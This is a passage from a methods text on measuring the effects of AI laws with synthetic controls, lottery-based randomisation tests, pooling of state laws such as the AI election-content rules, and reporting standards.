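| Three of 12 sectors | 220 | 0.005 |
| All 8 areas, two a year in random order | 2,520 | 0.0004 |

Eight areas are enough for a 5% test if a lottery picks two of them. The evaluator doesn't need Gamma, because the lottery sets the assignment probabilities. The p-value is valid even if the synthetic controls fit badly, though poor fits reduce power. Power can be low even with many units. If a lottery split the 50 American states into two equal groups and the evaluator compared their averages, the smallest detectable effect would be about $2.8\sqrt{1/25+1/25}$, or 0.8 standard deviations of the outcome. A good synthetic control should detect smaller effects, because it removes differences that past data can predict.

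Staging a rule provides this guarantee only if chance decides the order. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to listed uses such as recruitment eight months before they apply to regulated products. Legislators chose that order for reasons connected with the sectors, so comparing the two groups requires the same assumptions as comparing countries. Even if the order is random, groups that know they are next may prepare early, which shrinks the measured effect.

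Regulators can use a lottery even when a law already binds everyone. If an agency can audit four of 12 developers in the first year and chooses them by lottery, there are 495 possible draws. The test would measure the effect of an audit on companies already under the law, not the effect of the law itself. It would probably understate the effect of an audit, since the other eight developers know they could be audited next. The evaluator must analyse the same units that the lottery drew. If it drew states, adding data on thousands of programmers in each state would not increase the number of possible draws.

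A lottery with few units has a practical drawback. It may pick an area that no mixture of the others resembles. The estimate would be right on average over many lotteries, but the government holds only one. Abadie and Zhao (2022), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, therefore propose choosing the treated units deliberately. Their simplest version picks treated weights $w_j$ and control weights $v_j$ that minimise

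$$\Big\|\bar X - \sum_j w_j X_j\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\bar X - \sum_j v_j X_j\Big\|^2 ,$$

where $X_j$ holds unit $j$'s past outcomes and other characteristics and $\bar X$ is their average over all units. Each set of weights is non-negative and sums to one, and no unit can be in both groups. The treated group and the control group then both resemble the whole population.

This design can greatly reduce bias, but it does not provide a randomisation guarantee. Abadie and Zhao say that tests which reassign treatment across units are "not appropriate" for it. They instead compare the gaps after the start date with the gaps in "blank" periods, which are periods before the start date that the researcher leaves out of the fitting. Their example has five blank and five later periods, so there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten. The p-value of 0.004 is 1/252, the smallest possible. The test is exact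 if the common factors are exchangeable across the ten periods. A global AI shock at the start date would violate that condition.

*Synthetic Design* (2021) reports that, in simulations, choosing treated units by optimisation generally gave more power than choosing them at random, without a higher error rate. Abadie and Zhao point out that the paper's test requires outcomes without the rule to be independent and identically distributed over time, which is rare in economic data.

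A government can combine the two ideas by listing the assignments that match well and choosing one at random. The randomisation test is then exact over that list, but the list needs at least 20 assignments for a test at the 5% level. With no limit on group size, Abadie and Zhao's simplest design always gives at least two, because the treated and control groups can swap places without changing the match. With only two assignments, though, the p-value cannot be below 0.5.

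### Pooling several adopters

When several governments pass similar laws, the evaluator can test the laws together. California, New York and Illinois, together with the earlier pool of 17 donor states, make 20 states, which contain 1,140 possible sets of three adopters. If every set was equally likely to be the one that adopted, the smallest possible p-value falls from 1/18 to 1/1,140.

Pooling also makes a result much less sensitive to unequal chances. Suppose the states decided independently and each adopter had $r$ times the odds of legislating that each donor had. If the three adopters together are the most extreme set, the weighted p-value is

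$$\frac{r^3}{680 + 408r + 51r^2 + r^3}.$$

The smallest p-value that pooling the three states can give is 0.03 at $r = 5$, and it stays below 0.05 until $r$ reaches about 6.7. California alone, with the same donors, could not give a significant result at any $r$ of 1 or more. Pooling helps far more than any other remedy that does not need a lottery. But the states did not decide independently. New York's governor negotiated a text close to California's, and if one state's law caused the others, the three adoptions are closer to a single event. Pooling also does not reduce spillover from developers that operate in every state.

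*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) pooled a larger group of laws, passed by 26 American states between 2019 and 2025, that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it. The researchers collected websites, emails and posts on X for candidates who ran from 2023 to 2025, then used AI detectors to score each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). Their regression removes constant differences between states and changes common to all states in a year. The estimate therefore depends on states that changed legal status during the study, and only 14 did.

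| Candidates | Number | Estimated difference under a law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues did not find an effect, but their study could have missed a very large one. They call the overall difference "essentially zero", but the average score was only about 0.06 in 2024, and their transformation of the scores hardly alters values that small. The interval therefore runs from the near-disappearance of AI content to an increase of more than a third.

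The federal result is weaker than it looks. Of the 956 federal candidates, 938 ran in 2024 and the other 18 ran in special elections in 2023 and 2025. (An appendix says the sample runs to 2026, but the study's counts include no candidates from that year.) The regression can't estimate the effect of a state's law if the state had federal races in only one year. The special elections were in Arizona, Florida, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Virginia, and Utah appears to be the only one whose law came between two federal races. If so, the federal estimate has only one treated unit, which makes the regression's standard error far too small. The researchers say that their estimates are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

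Pooling assumes that the laws are similar enough to count as one treatment. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) warns that grouping laws raises power when their effects are similar but can lower it when their effects differ, and that even identical statutes differ in enforcement. Most of the campaign laws require a label, while those of Texas and Minnesota are prohibitions. Neither of those two states changed status during the study, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of law. A labelling law could also work perfectly without reducing AI content, because campaigns could label the content and use as much of it as before. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no labels on a sample of 505 X posts with images detected as AI, but they did not test whether labelling differed between states.

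Another problem arises when states adopt laws at different times, because this kind of regression also uses states that already have a law as comparisons for later adopters. Suppose an early law lowers the outcome by 2 in its first year and 6 in its second. A second state adopts the law a year later, and its outcome also falls by 2. The early state's outcome fell by a further 4 that year, so the comparison gives $-2-(-4)$, or +2, although both laws lowered the outcome. Comparing each adopter only with states that have no law yet avoids this error. Rubinstein and colleagues also suggest reporting a range for the effect in each state, since a legislature usually wants to know what a law did in one place.

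### Combining outcomes

An evaluator with only one adopter may still have several outcomes to measure. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (Arroyo, 2025) studies the Puerto Rican city's limits on late-night alcohol sales, which began in November 2023. The data are about as limited as those for many AI rules, with six donors, 19 quarters before the rule and six after it. Arroyo put seven outcomes for revenue, employment and crime on a common scale, averaged them, and fitted one set of weights to the average.

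Averaging reduces noise that affects only one outcome. If seven outcomes have equally large, independent errors, their average has $1/\sqrt7$, or 38%, as much noise as each one. The errors in San Juan had an average correlation of about 0.25, which raises that figure to 60%. A joint test also avoids the extra false positives from testing seven outcomes separately, but the shared weights fitted the individual outcomes somewhat worse than separate weights did.

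The number of jurisdictions does not change, however. With San Juan and six donors, the smallest placebo p-value is 1/7, or 0.143, whether there is one outcome or seven. Arroyo lowered this minimum to 1/14 by adding seven in-time placebos to the ranking, and San Juan ranked first, with a p-value of 0.071. This p-value is valid only if the actual result is exchangeable with both the other cities and the earlier dates. If the earlier dates rarely produce the largest ratio, San Juan is effectively compared with only six cities, and the true error rate stays near 1/7.

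The result also depends on the test. A statistic based on the median outcome in the first quarter gave 0.286, and the joint conformal test gave 0.600. Arroyo therefore puts more weight on the size of the effects. The largest is a rise of 67.8 hotel and restaurant jobs per 1,000 residents, or 7.59 standard deviations. In San Juan, which has about 340,000 residents, that would be about 23,000 jobs. The whole increase appeared in the first quarter, when the rule was in force for seven weeks. A break in the employment data seems a more likely explanation than Arroyo's suggestion that hotels, whose guests were exempt, hired more staff.

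The reported fit is inconclusive because the unit of the typical error for this outcome before the rule, 6.14, is unclear. The error is nearly as large as the effect if it is in standard deviations, but less than a tenth of the effect if it is in jobs per 1,000 residents, as the study's other figures suggest.

### What to report

Readers find it harder to judge how well researchers applied a method than to recognise which one they used. Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026), in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, had three experts assess 24 papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.93 on identifying the design and 0.75 on assessing its use. A report on a single-jurisdiction AI rule should therefore state:

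- $N$, with the reason for each excluded donor;
- the smallest attainable p-value, and the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time;
- the exact placebo p-value and, for a leave-two-out test, the proven ceiling on its error rate;
- the Gamma at which a significant result fails, with an estimate of how much likelier this government was to legislate than the others;
- the fit before the start date, for the treated unit and the donors, in the outcome's own units;
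- every specification tried, including start dates, donor pools, outcomes and statistics, with its result.

The wording of the conclusion should then match the evidence. For example, *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) calls its placebo analysis a "transparent diagnostic" rather than a test with formal guarantees about its error rate.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A lottery assigned the rule, and p is below 0.05 | "The randomisation test gives evidence that the rule changed the outcome." |
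| No lottery, and p is below 0.05 | "The result is significant if the chances of adoption were within these limits." |
| The treated unit ranks first of 12 | "The gap was the largest of 12. A 5% test could not have rejected." |
| Not significant, with low power | "We found no clear effect. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of three jobs per 100,000 workers, but only a 20% chance of detecting an effect of one." |
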